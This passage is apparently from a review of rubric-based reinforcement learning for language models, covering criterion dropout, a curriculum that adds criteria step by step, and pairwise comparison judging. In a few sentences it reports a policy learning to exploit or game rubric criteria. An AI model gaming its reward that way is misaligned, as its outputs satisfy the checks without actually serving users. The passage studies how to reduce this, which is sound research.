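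Many rubrics contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the effect of random dropping. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. Dropping them as a block removes the requirement 50% of the time, and this raised the gold score more than dropping them separately, in both subjects and at every model size. A method that gave more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses did worse than ordinary training. It may have increased the pressure on the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

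Dropout can make existing criteria harder to game, but it can't supply missing ones. The gold judge also used rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer the resulting answers.

### Introducing criteria one at a time

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) start training with one criterion, such as whether a story has a clear plot, then add others in a planned order, one every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. They based this schedule on a test in which they trained each policy on a single criterion. Scores on that criterion kept rising, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps.

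The method also replaces absolute scores with comparisons. The policy writes eight stories for each prompt, and a judge compares them in pairs on each active criterion. A story that beats five of the other seven earns 5/7 on that criterion. Because the stories compete with one another, they can't all get full marks, which would leave the policy with nothing to learn from. The judge is a frozen copy of the original model, so the method needs neither human labels nor a stronger model.

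Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories from the trained policy and the original 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and preferred the trained policy's stories 70.5% of the time. This is some of the best evidence that training against written criteria can improve creative writing, because the judgments come from people rather than another language model. It doesn't show how the method compares with RLHF or an ordinary rubric, since the annotators compared the policy's stories only with the original model's.

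GPT-5.2 made the comparison with other rubric methods, on a separate set of story prompts.

| Training method | Win rate over original model |
|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% |
| Fixed rubric with dropout, absolute scores | 65.7% |
| Fixed rubric, comparisons | 69.6% |
| Changing criteria, absolute scores | 55.7% |
| Changing criteria, comparisons | 73.9% |

For stories, most of the improvement came from using comparisons, and changing the criteria helped only in combination with them. Comparisons added less on HealthBench. A fixed rubric with absolute scores improved the original model's score by 8.3%, changing the criteria raised the gain to 13.4%, and adding comparisons raised it to 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can give reliable absolute scores on factual criteria, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, but is less reliable when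 scoring a plot.

The full method also preserved more variety. Its policy's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its word choices are, ended at 93% of its starting value, compared with 73% for the fixed rubric with absolute scores. The fixed-rubric policy repeated more phrases and sometimes inserted foreign words into its stories.

This approach needs fewer labels but more computation for judging. Eight stories form 28 pairs, so once all 13 criteria are active, the judge makes 364 comparisons for every prompt. Sixteen stories would require 1,560. Motwani and colleagues suggest running a tournament instead of comparing every pair, which would need far fewer comparisons, but they have not tested it.
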